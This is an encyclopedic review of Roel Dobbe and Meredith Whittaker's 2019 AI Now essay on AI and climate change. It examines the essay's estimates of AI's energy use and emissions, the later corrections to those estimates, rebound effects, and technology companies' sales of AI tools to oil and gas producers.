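# Roel Dobbe and Meredith Whittaker on AI and climate change (AI Now Institute, 2019)

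## The 2019 essay, the AI Now report and their authors

*AI and Climate Change: How they're connected, and what we can do about it* is an essay by Roel Dobbe and Meredith Whittaker on how artificial intelligence (AI) contributes to global warming. The AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University that studies the social consequences of AI, published it on 17 October 2019. Dobbe and Whittaker argue that AI uses a large and growing amount of energy, and that the companies behind it sell it to oil and gas producers, who use it to find and extract fuel faster. Two months later, Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019) reused much of the text in the *AI Now 2019 Report*, the institute's annual survey of the field. Both publications appeared three years before ChatGPT, when few people outside the industry thought about how much electricity language models use.

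### The authors

Dobbe came to AI and climate change through work on power grids. He trained at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands in control engineering, the study of how to keep a machine or network stable by continuously measuring and adjusting it. He then earned a doctorate at Berkeley, where, according to TU Delft, one of his two advisers belonged to the university's Energy and Resources Group. From 2018 to 2020 he was a postdoctoral researcher at AI Now. The institute lists only one climate publication older than the essay, an August 2019 paper on using machine learning to run electricity networks, which is a use of AI that might help the climate.

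Whittaker studied literature and critical theory and joined Google in 2006 without a computing degree (Strobl, *Meredith Whittaker*, 2026). She founded a research group there and later co-founded AI Now. She was also a central organiser of the Google walkout, according to re:publica's conference biography, *Meredith Whittaker*. In November 2018, some 20,000 employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. She left Google in July 2019, three months before the essay came out, after speaking out and organising protests against the company, according to Popular Science's *Signal's new president is a privacy advocate and active critic*.

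Dobbe is now an assistant professor at Delft, where he directs the Sociotechnical AI Systems Lab. Whittaker is now president of Signal, the organisation behind the encrypted messaging app, and chief advisor to the AI Now Institute.

### Footprint, training and enabled emissions

Three terms recur in any discussion of the essay.

A carbon footprint is the weight of greenhouse gas that an activity causes to be emitted. Some gases warm the planet much more than others, so analysts convert each into the weight of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect and add up the results, using the unit CO2e. A running computer's footprint is mostly the electricity it uses multiplied by the emissions per unit of electricity on its grid. A job that needs 1,000 kilowatt-hours causes 500 kilograms of emissions on a grid that releases half a kilogram per kilowatt-hour, and very little on a grid powered by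 dams and wind turbines. This is why Dobbe and Whittaker care where data centres are as well as how many there are. A fuller count includes emissions from mining, manufacturing and disposing of the hardware.

Training is the computation that produces an AI model. The developer runs many examples through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Answering a question with the trained model takes far less computation than training did, but users may ask billions of questions. Training happens once per model, while use continues for as long as people want the model, so a figure for one can't be used to estimate the other.

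Enabled emissions come from activities that AI makes cheaper or faster. If a program helps a company pump more crude from a field, the carbon dioxide from burning that extra crude is an enabled emission. Dobbe and Whittaker do not use the term, but half their case depends on the idea. Enabled emissions are separate from those produced by generating electricity for the computers, and could be much larger. They are also much harder to measure, because someone has to estimate how much oil the company would have produced without the program, and how much of the extra oil replaced oil from elsewhere.

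### The climate strike

The essay opens with the Global Climate Strike of 20 September 2019, when workers from 12 technology companies joined marches and walkouts that students had begun. The workers made four demands of their employers: zero carbon emissions by 2030, no contracts with fossil fuel companies, no money for lobbying or other efforts to deny climate change, and no harm to climate refugees and the communities that warming hits first. The Tech Workers Coalition, an organisation of workers in the industry, had published these demands three days earlier in *Tech Workers Are Walking Out on Friday for the Global Climate Strike* (2019). Shortly before the strike, TriplePundit listed nine of the companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter.

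The number of technology workers involved in the climate protests was modest. Fortune (2019) reported that more than 1,500 Amazon employees planned to walk out, and Reuters' *In tech 'awakening,' US workers at Google, Amazon join climate protests* (2019) described hundreds of technology workers marching in San Francisco and Seattle. In *Is The Tech Sector Going On Climate Strike?*, Barrett (2019) considered the pledges tiny compared with earlier walkouts in the industry.

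More people signed letters than marched. In the spring of 2019, GeekWire reported that more than 7,600 Amazon employees had signed a letter asking the board for a comprehensive climate plan and asking the company to back a shareholder resolution to the same end. The signatories also wanted Amazon to stop helping oil companies find deposits. Crawford and colleagues later gave the count as 8,695 in the annual report.

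Amazon and Google responded with promises about their own energy use, but not about their business with oil producers. On the day before the strike, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, promised to move the company off fossil fuels by 2030, and Google announced that it would buy 1.6 gigawatts of wind and solar power. After the strike, more than 1,000 Google employees made all four demands in their own letter, which specifically asked for an end to contracts that "enable or accelerate" extraction, according to ITPro's *More than 1,000 Google employees demand carbon footprint reduction by 2030*. In January 2020, more than 300 Amazon workers publicly criticised the company's climate record, even though they told Fortune (2020) that a company policy put their jobs at risk for doing so.

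Criticism from Amazon employees has since moved closer to the essay's argument. In 2019 they complained about the company's delivery vans, data centres and oil contracts. Fortune (2025) reported that in late 2025 over 1,000 of its roughly 1.53 million employees signed an open letter accusing Amazon of "casting aside its climate goals to build AI".

Dobbe and Whittaker drew on the strike for more than their opening paragraph. The organisers' web page, the Tech Workers Coalition's *Climate Strike*, gives the same examples of Amazon, Microsoft and Google courting the oil industry. Its passage on climate refugees also appears almost word for word in the essay, including the figure of 7 million people displaced by extreme weather in the first half of 2019. Dobbe and Whittaker do not credit the page, but they may have helped write it. The essay therefore began close to a campaign, and readers should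 expect its evidence to favour the case against the companies. The overlap does not make any of its claims false.

### The argument and its evidence

Dobbe and Whittaker begin their case with computing in general. They take their main numbers from two researchers, Lotfi Belkhir and Ahmed Elmeligi, who calculated that the technology sector would account for 3.0 to 3.6% of global greenhouse gas emissions by 2020, and perhaps 14% by 2040. Both figures are modelled estimates, and the second is an extrapolation over two decades. Dobbe and Whittaker also use a 2017 Greenpeace survey of where the large internet companies get their electricity.

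Dobbe and Whittaker write that AI developers believe bigger models are better, and they quote Rich Sutton, a researcher at Google's sister company DeepMind, expressing that view. They cite a count by the AI company OpenAI, in which the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. They also cite Emma Strubell and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts, who calculated that training a single language model emitted about 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

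These three items don't include a figure for AI's share of computing's footprint, and nobody could derive one from them. The trend covers only the largest training runs, which can grow for years and still be a small part of what data centres do. The passage is headed "AI Makes Tech Dirtier", and in 2019 Dobbe and Whittaker had decent grounds for saying that AI increased emissions, but not for saying by how much.

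For the oil industry, Dobbe and Whittaker instead cite public sales material. Amazon had offered a conference session on predicting the next oil field "in seconds" with machine learning, Microsoft had held an event on AI for oil and gas, Google's cloud business had a division for energy customers, and C3 IoT, a company that began with renewable energy, now had Shell as a client. They also cite a *Guardian* investigation into technology companies' payments to groups that campaign against climate laws. The sales material is good evidence that companies wanted the business but poor evidence of how much additional oil anyone extracted, which Dobbe and Whittaker do not estimate.

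Christophe McGlade and Paul Ekins calculated in 2015 that a third of the world's oil reserves, half of its gas and more than 80% of its coal must stay in the ground until 2050 if warming is to stay below 2 °C. If they are right, selling any tool meant to find more oil works against that target, even if the tool runs on clean electricity. The charge against such sales is therefore separate from the charge about emissions from powering data centres, and a company could be guilty of either one alone. For example, it could run its data centres entirely on wind and still sell tools for finding oil.

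Dobbe and Whittaker next argue that companies publish little about their energy use and face no pressure to publish more. Belkhir and Elmeligi had to estimate the energy consumption of data centres in 2018 from 2008 data. Greenpeace found Amazon's cloud business "almost completely non-transparent", so the millions of organisations renting its computers could not work out their own footprints either. This evidence comes from people who looked for data and failed to get it, and it is convincing. But if the public data are this bad, the 14% figure at the start of the essay deserves much less confidence than its precision suggests. Dobbe and Whittaker reply in effect that companies choose not to disclose their energy use. They hold that a company can easily compute the figure, that withholding it protects the company, and that a regulator could require its release.

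Dobbe and Whittaker then make seven policy recommendations, ranging from compulsory disclosure to curbs on AI for fossil fuel extraction. They base their urgency on the climate science of the day, which they summarise as eight and a half years of emissions at the current rate before the world exhausts its carbon budget, the total it can still emit within a given limit on warming. Six of the recommendations concern energy and emissions. The other is a halt to surveillance technology that harms migrants. Nothing earlier in the argument supports it, and it responds instead to the strike's fourth demand.

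Dobbe and Whittaker mention the industry's promise that AI will help solve climate problems, but they treat it as marketing. They never estimate how much AI might help, for instance in running power grids, which Dobbe knew well. Their argument that AI does some harm to the climate does not depend on that estimate, but readers would need it to judge whether AI is bad for the climate on balance.

### From the essay to the annual report

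Crawford and colleagues published the *AI Now 2019 Report* on 12 December 2019. Its sixteen authors include Dobbe and Whittaker. The report is about 100 pages long and has 12 recommendations. The climate section is on pages 47 to 49, and much of its wording comes directly from the essay, which the authors cite in endnote 371.

Of the few differences between the essay and the report, the important one is how they present the forecast for the technology sector's share of emissions. In the essay, Dobbe and Whittaker wrote that it "could increase to 14% by 2040", assuming that data traffic and storage kept growing exponentially, and gave no alternative scenario. Crawford and colleagues call the same figure a worst case in the report, which is a better description and makes the report the better source to quote. They also support the charge about oil with a claim from the technology magazine *Logic*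 about oil and gas companies' share of the cloud computing market. The October essay had given no number for the size of that business.

The October essay and the December AI Now report share authors, sentences and sources, so they are not independent evidence. If Belkhir and Elmeligi were wrong, both documents repeat the error.

The report places the climate material within a broader argument, made throughout, that AI concentrates power in the hands of those who already have it. Crawford and colleagues apply this argument to software that manages workers, face recognition, and systems that claim to read emotions from expressions. Climate change fits the argument fairly well. A few companies own the computers, decide what the public may learn about their energy use, and choose which customers to serve, while the harm falls on people with no say in any of it. On this reading, secrecy is at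 the centre of the climate problem, whereas in the essay it was one of several difficulties. The argument also explains why the report gives so much room to strikes and petitions. Crawford and colleagues present tenants, students and employees as the people who were actually holding the industry back that year, and the Amazon letter is one of their examples.

A reader can accept the figures and still reject the thesis, because a data centre's emissions warm the planet by the same amount whether one company owns it or many do. But the thesis affects which remedy people seek. Someone who blames wasteful software will ask for better software, while someone who blames unaccountable power will ask for disclosure and legal limits.

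### What the authors wrote later

Both returned to the subject in later work. Whittaker's *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) is about the hold that large technology companies have over AI research, and in 2024 she wrote a paper with Gaël Varoquaux and Sasha Luccioni against the belief that bigger AI is better. In 2023, Dobbe and Bogdana Rakova proposed that people who audit algorithms should look at ecological as well as social harm. TU Delft says Dobbe's work informed the environmental assessments in the European Union's AI Act.

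Dobbe's fullest later statement is in a policy brief of February 2025, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. In it, he responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI by 96 experts, published the week before. Dobbe (2025) mainly objects that the experts treat safety as a property of models, when in his view it belongs to whole systems, including people and institutions. He also raises the environment twice. Early on, he describes AI as out of step with several "planetary crises" and points to American plans to power new data centres with fossil fuels. Later, he attacks the faith in scale and cites the 2019 essay for the environmental consequences of scaling. He acknowledges that the experts list environmental risks, but objects that they also treat further scaling as potentially pivotal to progress.

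That winter, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to match the best American ones with far less computation. Dobbe expects a rebound effect, in which a cheaper service attracts so much extra use that part or all of the saving disappears. He and Whittaker gave the same warning in 2019. The brief is evidence that Dobbe still held this view, but it contains no new measurements of energy or emissions, so it does little to show that he was right.

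*A Digital and Green Transition Series*, which AI Now published in April 2021, is probably not a sequel by Dobbe and Whittaker, though it sometimes looks like one. It is about whether AI would help or hinder a Green New Deal, and the institute lists it without an author. It has the same title as a webinar that the Green group in the European Parliament held that February. The webinar programme, Greens/EFA's *A Digital and Green Transition* (2021), lists Theodora Dryer, who co-wrote the 2019 report with fifteen others, as speaking for the institute. Neither Dobbe nor Whittaker was on the panel.

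## Estimates of the energy use and emissions of AI

Dobbe and Whittaker made no measurements of their own and based their case on energy mainly on two published estimates, one for the whole technology sector and one for a single computing project at Google. Other researchers have since corrected both estimates downward by large factors. But the electricity use that worried Dobbe and Whittaker has grown a great deal, mostly after the essay came out.

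### The technology sector's share of emissions

Belkhir and Elmeligi (2018), in *Assessing ICT global emissions footprint*, counted emissions from devices such as computers and phones, communication networks, and data centres. They included the energy used to make and run devices, but only the energy used to run networks and data centres. They projected the growth of each part to get the essay's two figures, 3.0 to 3.6% of global emissions by 2020 and 14% by 2040.

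Data centres were the weakest part of the count. The most reliable way to estimate their electricity use is bottom-up, by multiplying the amount of equipment in the world by the power each item draws. Few people do this because it takes so much data and time. The Aspen Global Change Institute's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) describes the usual shortcut, which is to scale up an old bottom-up figure in line with some measure of the market. Belkhir and Elmeligi started from 254 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) in 2008 and scaled it by investment in data centres. They used a figure that old because they relied only on public, peer-reviewed sources, and companies had published little since.

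The shortcut fails if equipment becomes much more efficient while spending rises, as happened. In February 2020, Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science*, using a new bottom-up count, that data centres used 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010, although the amount of computing had risen by 550%. Freitag, Berners-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The real climate and transformative impact of ICT*, converted this to about 129 million tonnes of CO2e. Belkhir and Elmeligi had forecast nearly four times as much for 2020, 495 million tonnes, and Belkhir told the reviewers that the forecast was too high. Belkhir and Elmeligi's starting figure for 2008 was already higher than Masanet's for 2018.

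Dobbe and Whittaker could not have read Masanet's estimate, which came out four months after their essay. But they don't mention a similar estimate of 194 TWh for 2014, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) had published in 2017.

The essay's share of "global greenhouse emissions", 3.0 to 3.6%, also seems to be too high by more than half, even if the tonnage behind it is right. Freitag and colleagues give Belkhir and Elmeligi's average forecast for 2020 as 1,207 million tonnes, and they put the range at 1.9 to 2.3% of world emissions. The tonnage is the same, so the difference must come from the world total. The higher percentages imply a total of about 37 billion tonnes a year, which is roughly the world's carbon dioxide emissions alone. The lower ones imply about 57 billion, which would include methane and the other greenhouse gases.

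Belkhir and Elmeligi also compared their 2040 forecast with the world's emissions in 2016, so the 14% is not a forecast of the sector's share in 2040, which would also depend on other industries' emissions that year. They considered linear and exponential growth and judged the exponential path, which Dobbe and Whittaker quote, more realistic. Data-centre energy use stayed nearly flat for a decade, which is strong evidence against that judgement.

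The ICT sector's footprint is still substantial. Freitag and colleagues find that peer-reviewed studies put it at 1.8 to 2.8% of world emissions in 2020, or 2.1 to 3.9% after adding parts of the supply chain they leave out. *Measuring the Emissions and Energy Footprint of the ICT Sector*, a report by the World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union, gives at least 1.7%. Ericsson's *ICT sector carbon footprint 2020* gives the lowest figure, 1.4%, or 764 million tonnes. Belkhir (2018), in *How smartphones are heating up the planet*, had predicted the same tonnage for data centres and networks alone.

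Ericsson sells network equipment, and Freitag and colleagues warn that outsiders can't check the confidential company data its researchers used. Belkhir and Elmeligi had no obvious conflict of interest and used open data, but the data were old. On balance, the essay's figure for 2020 is high but within the range of later estimates, and its figure for 2040 has little support.

### How much of this is AI

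These figures all cover far more than AI. By the essay's numbers, data centres and networks make up 69% of the sector's footprint, which leaves 31% for devices. Belkhir thought smartphones were the most surprising part of the study. He expected them to cause 125 million tonnes of emissions in 2020, at least 85% of it from manufacturing. Keeping phones for longer would cut those emissions, whatever happened to AI.

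The best evidence on AI's share of energy use around 2019 comes from Google. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports that machine learning used 10 to 15% of the company's energy in each of three weeks measured, one in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Google used 15.4 TWh in 2020, so its AI took roughly 1.5 to 2.3 TWh, or about 1% of Masanet's figure for all the world's data centres. Other companies published no such figure, and most of the paper's authors work at Google. But Google was one of the heaviest users of AI, so if its share was this low, AI was probably a small part of data-centre energy use when Dobbe and Whittaker wrote.

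*Decrease in ICT's carbon footprint slows down*, by Ericsson, estimates that the ICT sector used nearly 1,100 TWh of electricity in 2024, up from about 940 TWh in 2020, and attributes the continuing growth largely to AI. The sector's emissions still fell slightly because it used more renewable power. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres alone used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 TWh by 2030. The 2024 figure is about twice Masanet's estimate for 2018, though the methods differ.

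Forecasts remain unreliable. A year earlier, the IEA had thought that data centres, AI and cryptocurrency together could use more than 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2026. No one has a firm figure for AI's share of the total. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) calls it hard to estimate.

### The 300,000-kilogram model

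The essay's most striking number comes from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). They ran several language models on their own chips for up to a day each, recorded the power the chips drew, and multiplied it by the training times the models' developers had published. They multiplied the result by 1.58, to allow for cooling and other overheads in an average data centre, and by 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the American average.

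The method gives emissions of 192 pounds (87 kilograms) for the larger version of the Transformer, the 2017 design that most later language models are based on. This is about a tenth of one passenger's share of the emissions from a flight between New York and San Francisco.

The 300,000 kilograms in the essay belong to something else, a neural architecture search. In such a search a program tries thousands of model designs to find a good one. David So and colleagues at Google had used one to find an improved Transformer, and had reported that it took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step took as long as a step in training the large Transformer on eight graphics chips, which gives 274,120 hours. The rest is multiplication:

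1,515.43 watts × 274,120 hours × 1.58 ÷ 1,000 = 656,347 kilowatt-hours

656,347 kilowatt-hours × 0.954 = 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes

Dobbe and Whittaker rounded up Strubell and colleagues' estimate of the emissions from a search for a model design, and attributed them to "training this one AI model". By Strubell and colleagues' figures, training the model once produced about one three-thousandth as much. The mistake was easy to make, because their table lists the search under the heading "Training one model", and many journalists made it too. The difference matters because a developer runs a search once, and anyone can then train the resulting design many times.

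The estimate of 284 tonnes was also wrong for the search itself. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated the figure as 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Their team included the people who had run the search, and they explain the gap in two steps.

First, to save money, So and colleagues tested candidate designs on a smaller model rather than at full size. This cut the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and they also gave the model an eighth as much data per step. Together these changes cut the computation by a factor of 18.7, which brings the estimate down to 15.2 tonnes.

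Second, Google ran the search on its own AI chips, which did 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of energy, in a data centre with an energy overhead of 10% instead of 58%. Together, these two differences account for the remaining factor of about five. Clean electricity did not contribute to the gap, since the grid in Georgia, where the search ran, was slightly dirtier than the American average.

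Most of these authors worked for Google and had an interest in a low estimate. However, outsiders can check the larger correction because So and colleagues described the small test models in their original paper, though not prominently. Only the factor of five depends on Google's internal records. Strubell also made suggestions on the draft.

| Computation | Electricity (kWh) | Emissions (tonnes) | Source |
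|---|---|---|---|
| Training the large Transformer once | 201 | 0.087 | Strubell and colleagues |
| Architecture search, first estimate | 656,347 | 284 | Strubell and colleagues |
| Architecture search, corrected | 7,500 | 3.2 | Patterson and colleagues |
| Training GPT-3 once | 1,287,000 | 552 | Patterson and colleagues |

The last row is for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020. Dobbe and Whittaker's emissions figure was wrong for the model they described, but training GPT-3 about a year later produced nearly twice that amount.

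The same source had a better figure for Dobbe and Whittaker's purpose. Strubell and colleagues went through the logs of a language-processing system they had built, so they knew exactly which jobs had run. Training the system once produced 39 pounds of carbon dioxide. Developing it took 4,789 runs over six months, and all the tuning and experiments produced 78,468 pounds, about 2,000 times as much. The result supports the general worry that published models account for only a small part of researchers' computing.

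All these quantities are small by current standards. The mistaken estimate for the search comes to about 415 megawatt-hours without the overhead. The largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, has 946 megawatts of electrical capacity for computing, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). It could use 415 megawatt-hours in 26 minutes, and would need 26 seconds to use as much electricity as the search Google actually ran.

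### Where the electricity comes from

Dobbe and Whittaker take their figures on power supply from *Clicking Clean*, a 2017 Greenpeace survey by Gary Cook and colleagues. They report that Amazon Prime, HBO and Netflix each got less than 22% of their electricity from renewable sources. The local utility in Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, got 1% of its electricity from renewables. These figures cover video streaming and one utility, so they show that much of the internet ran on fossil fuels but provide little information about AI.

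Strubell and colleagues took more relevant figures from the same survey, for companies that rent computers to AI developers. These put the renewable share of energy at 17% for Amazon, 32% for Microsoft and 56% for Google. Google says that since 2017 it has bought as much renewable energy as it uses. Both can be true because the usual accounting rules, as Patterson and colleagues explain, let a company match electricity used in Georgia in July with clean energy bought in Montana in November. If only clean power from the same grid in the same hour counts, the Georgia data centre's electricity was 31% carbon-free when the search ran there.

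Location makes a large difference to emissions. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues could train a model in Oklahoma with about a fifth of the emissions per kilowatt-hour of an average American data centre. This supports Dobbe and Whittaker's interest in where companies build data centres, and it means nobody can work out a model's emissions from its size alone.

### Bigger models

Dobbe and Whittaker's argument about the future depends on growth in computation. They took from OpenAI a doubling time of 3.5 months (OpenAI now gives 3.4) for the computation used in the largest training runs, which means it grew more than tenfold each year. That trend could not last. If it had continued for six years after GPT-3, the largest run would have needed over two million times as much computation as GPT-3. On GPT-3's hardware, that would take about 3,000 TWh, roughly a tenth of the world's electricity.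 Even with chips a hundred times as efficient, the run would take Colossus 2 more than three years at full power.

By contrast, Patterson and colleagues at Google predicted in 2022 that the total emissions from training would level off and then fall within the decade if everyone in the field used efficient models, specialised chips, cloud data centres and locations with clean energy. With these methods, Google could match the original Transformer's quality in 2021 with 747 times lower emissions than in 2017. Its language model GLaM outperformed GPT-3 using a third of the energy and producing a fourteenth of the emissions.

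But these comparisons hold quality fixed or nearly so, and developers went on to build better models than GPT-3. The paper's evidence on totals was also weaker than it looked. AI's share of Google's energy use held steady, but Google's total use grew from 12.2 TWh in 2019 to 15.4 TWh in 2020, so AI's use presumably grew by about a quarter. The forecast also covered only training, although three-fifths of the energy Google used for AI already went to running the models.

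Growth since then has gone against the forecast. Not counting cooling, Colossus 2 would use about 8.3 TWh in a year at full capacity, more than half of what all of Google used in 2020. Varoquaux and colleagues note that Microsoft and Google both said in 2024 that they would miss climate targets because of AI's demand for energy. There is no sign yet of a plateau, though the decade isn't over and no one publishes a world total for training alone.

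Dobbe and Whittaker call the belief in bigger models "inherently flawed" but give no argument for this. Whittaker gives one in a later paper with Varoquaux and Luccioni. They show that on tasks such as outlining organs in medical scans or finding objects in photographs, performance improves little beyond a certain model size, and a model of about one gigabyte does well. For the tables of figures that businesses keep, simple methods based on decision trees perform better than neural networks and run faster. General-purpose models also use more energy per query than models built for one task, so a company wastes electricity if it uses a chatbot where a search index would do.

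This is convincing for the narrow tasks they examine, but much less so as a claim about what large models can do, and they concede that scale is useful in some cases. Patterson and colleagues describe GShard, a Google model that translates 100 languages into English. Bigger versions translated better in nearly every language, and the gains were largest for those with little text to learn from, such as Yoruba. Design also mattered. The biggest version used only a small part of the model for each word, and training it took about a tenth of the computation needed for a much smaller conventional model. Still, critics can't argue that developers get nothing for the electricity they use. They can object to how much is used, and to the use of very large models for work that small ones do equally well.

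### The rebound effect

Dobbe and Whittaker argue that a rebound effect would cancel the savings from more efficient computing, but neither of their two pieces of evidence fully supports this.

Internet traffic grew 1.7 million-fold between 1997 and 2017, while chips became twice as efficient every two years, or about 1,000 times more efficient overall. Data centres used roughly 70 TWh in 2000 and 205 TWh in 2018, a far smaller increase than the 1,700-fold rise suggested by dividing traffic growth by efficiency gains. Traffic is a poor guide to energy use because moving a gigabyte of video takes little computation, and network equipment draws much the same power whether it is busy or idle. Freitag and colleagues explain that operators build for the busiest hour, so extra traffic increases energy use mainly when it forces them to add capacity. The industry body GSMA, in *Frequently Asked Questions*,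 estimates that the whole sector's electricity use grew by only 15% between 2010 and 2020.

The second is a study of ride-sharing by Nicolas Coulombel and colleagues. Dobbe and Whittaker attribute it to "researchers in the UK", but it simulated travel in Paris. In the simulation, sharing made car trips cheaper and roads clearer, so people drove more, which cancelled 68 to 77% of the expected saving in carbon dioxide. Dobbe and Whittaker introduce the rebound effect as growth that "cancels out the gains", but in this study it cancelled most of the gain, not all of it. A simulation of car travel may also tell us little about computers.

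A rebound of more than 100%, where efficiency raises total consumption, is called the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons. Masanet's figures show how hard it is to test for. Between 2010 and 2018 computing grew 6.5-fold and energy use grew by 6%, so growth in use cancelled slightly more than the whole saving from efficiency. This could be the paradox, or people might have wanted much of that computing anyway, as phones and video spread, in which case efficiency prevented a large rise in energy use. To tell which happened, researchers would have to estimate how much computing people would have bought at the old price. Freitag and colleagues accept that nobody has proved the paradox for computing, but they think it risky to assume that it doesn't apply.

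Varoquaux and colleagues give an example from AI of a rebound. In 2012 the AlexNet model showed that a few graphics chips could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors. Developers then bought more graphics chips instead of keeping the savings, and the newest language models train for millions of chip-hours. This is a better example of a rebound than internet traffic, because the efficient method clearly made the larger models possible. But it is only one case, and the models also became far more useful, which could explain some of the growth.

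In 2025, Luccioni, Emma Strubell and AI Now co-founder Kate Crawford wrote *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*. They argue that counting the electricity and water used by data centres misses these indirect effects, and that researchers need to study business incentives and social habits as well as hardware. Their argument is conceptual and does not establish how much extra use has offset AI's efficiency gains.

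## AI sold to oil and gas companies

Dobbe and Whittaker spend two short paragraphs on the oil industry, and most of their evidence there is advertising. Technology companies had by then signed contracts with the industry, at least one of them accompanied by a production forecast. Those contracts would have been stronger evidence.

### Sales pitches and contracts

Amazon's session "Predicting the Next Oil Field in Seconds with Machine Learning" was a pitch to customers. It may have been part of the company's 2018 user conference in Las Vegas, which Oil IT Journal's *Amazon Web Services Re:Invent 2018 oil and gas track* covered. A speaker at the conference described a program that recognises patterns in seismic data. Training it took eight hours on a fairly powerful PC and 30 minutes on a computer rented from Amazon. These figures measure computing time, not how much oil anyone found.

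Microsoft's event "Empowering Oil & Gas with AI" was marketing too. But Dobbe and Whittaker leave out a deal that Microsoft announced eight months before their essay with XTO Energy, an ExxonMobil subsidiary that drills for shale oil in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. Microsoft said its technology could add as much as 50,000 barrels a day by 2025.

Google hired Darryl Willis, a former BP executive, in 2018 to build up its cloud business with oil and gas companies. *Oil in the Cloud* (Greenpeace, 2020) reports that Willis left for Microsoft in August 2019 and that Google reorganised its cloud business without a dedicated oil and gas unit. The essay's description of Google may therefore have been out of date within months, if it wasn't already. However, Google signed a contract in May 2019 with Schlumberger, an oilfield services company that sells exploration software to producers.

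Dobbe and Whittaker name Shell, Baker Hughes and Engie as customers of C3, and write that C3 helps them "expedite their extraction of fossil fuel". Shell extracts oil, and Baker Hughes sells equipment and services to companies that do. Engie is a French utility that sold its exploration and production business in 2018.

The *Guardian* investigation seems to be the newspaper's October 2019 report on Google, whose published list of political contributions included more than a dozen groups that had campaigned against climate laws. The list gave no sums, so it doesn't support the phrase "massive amounts of money". The payments are unrelated to AI, though they are a reason to doubt Google's climate promises.

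Estimates of how much technology companies sell to the oil and gas industry differ widely. The Associated Press, quoted by The Energy Mix, put the industry's spending on cloud services at about $20 billion a year, a tenth of the world market. Greenpeace cites a BloombergNEF figure of $2.5 billion for cloud computing and advanced analytics in 2020. The two figures must cover very different things. Roussilhe, Dromard and Mitra (2026), in *Counting own goals*, traced payments between industries and found that about 2% of the technology sector's output by value went to oil and gas between 2000 and 2022. In 2022, oil and gas received more than four times as much as renewable and nuclear energy. Their figures include telephone services and printing, so they are a poor guide to spending on AI.

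### From a seismic survey to a working well

Companies look for oil by sending sound waves into the ground and recording the echoes. Computers turn the echoes into a three-dimensional picture, and geologists trace the boundaries between layers of rock, looking for shapes that could trap oil or gas. A neural network can learn to trace these boundaries from examples, as Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advertises. Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* quotes the Boston Consulting Group as reporting that AI has cut the time needed to process a survey from a year to about two weeks.

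A recent example is the Norwegian company Equinor, which re-examined the Norwegian continental shelf with "new seismic technology and AI" and made 27 new discoveries, according to *AI Was Supposed to Cut Emissions* (Hofmann, 2026). Its chief technology officer, Hege Skryseth, told investors that reprocessing made the images much sharper. Sharper images can reveal deposits that geologists missed, and they save the company money by helping it avoid some dry wells. But Equinor changed its seismic technology and its software together, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 27 discoveries it would have made without AI.

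Skryseth also says AI makes well planning more efficient. Software can use the results of earlier wells to compare many possible paths through the rock, and a better path yields more oil for the same amount of drilling. Lower costs also raise output, because companies don't extract a deposit if doing so would cost more than the oil would sell for. IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids* reports that Goldman Sachs thinks AI could cut the cost of drilling new American wells by about 30% and increase recoverable reserves by 8 to 20%.

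Once a well is running, sensors record temperatures, pressures and flows, and engineers use a model trained on past breakdowns to predict pump failures. The Norwegian oil company Aker BP uses software hosted by Google to reduce drilling stoppages, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars an hour in lost production. Some of the gain comes only from producing oil sooner. The software company SoftServe, in *How Machine Learning Drives Artificial Lift Performance*, calls production lost to pump failures "deferred" because the oil company can still pump the oil later.

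Hofmann reports that AI saved Equinor $130 million in a year, a small sum for a company with revenue of about $100 billion. The technology was also less advanced than the sales material implied. Roussilhe and colleagues cite a review of 20 years of digital oilfield projects, which found that few of the tools had matured by 2024 and companies were still scaling up deep learning.

### The case for leaving oil in the ground

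Dobbe and Whittaker justify curbs on AI tools for oil and gas companies with work by McGlade and Ekins, who began with a limit of about 1,100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2011 and 2050. Staying within it would give at least an even chance of keeping warming below 2 °C. Burning all known fossil fuel reserves would release about three times as much. McGlade and Ekins used a model of the world energy system to find the cheapest way to meet demand within the limit, and counted the reserves left unused. They found that production of unconventional oil could not increase within the limit. Unconventional oil includes the tar sands of Alberta, where Microsoft announced a partnership with the producer Suncor in late 2019.

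McGlade and Ekins's limit applies to the world's total emissions. If a company discovered cheap oil while a more expensive field elsewhere went unused, the climate would be no worse off. The argument for curbs therefore depends on evidence that cheaper extraction raises the total amount of fuel burned.

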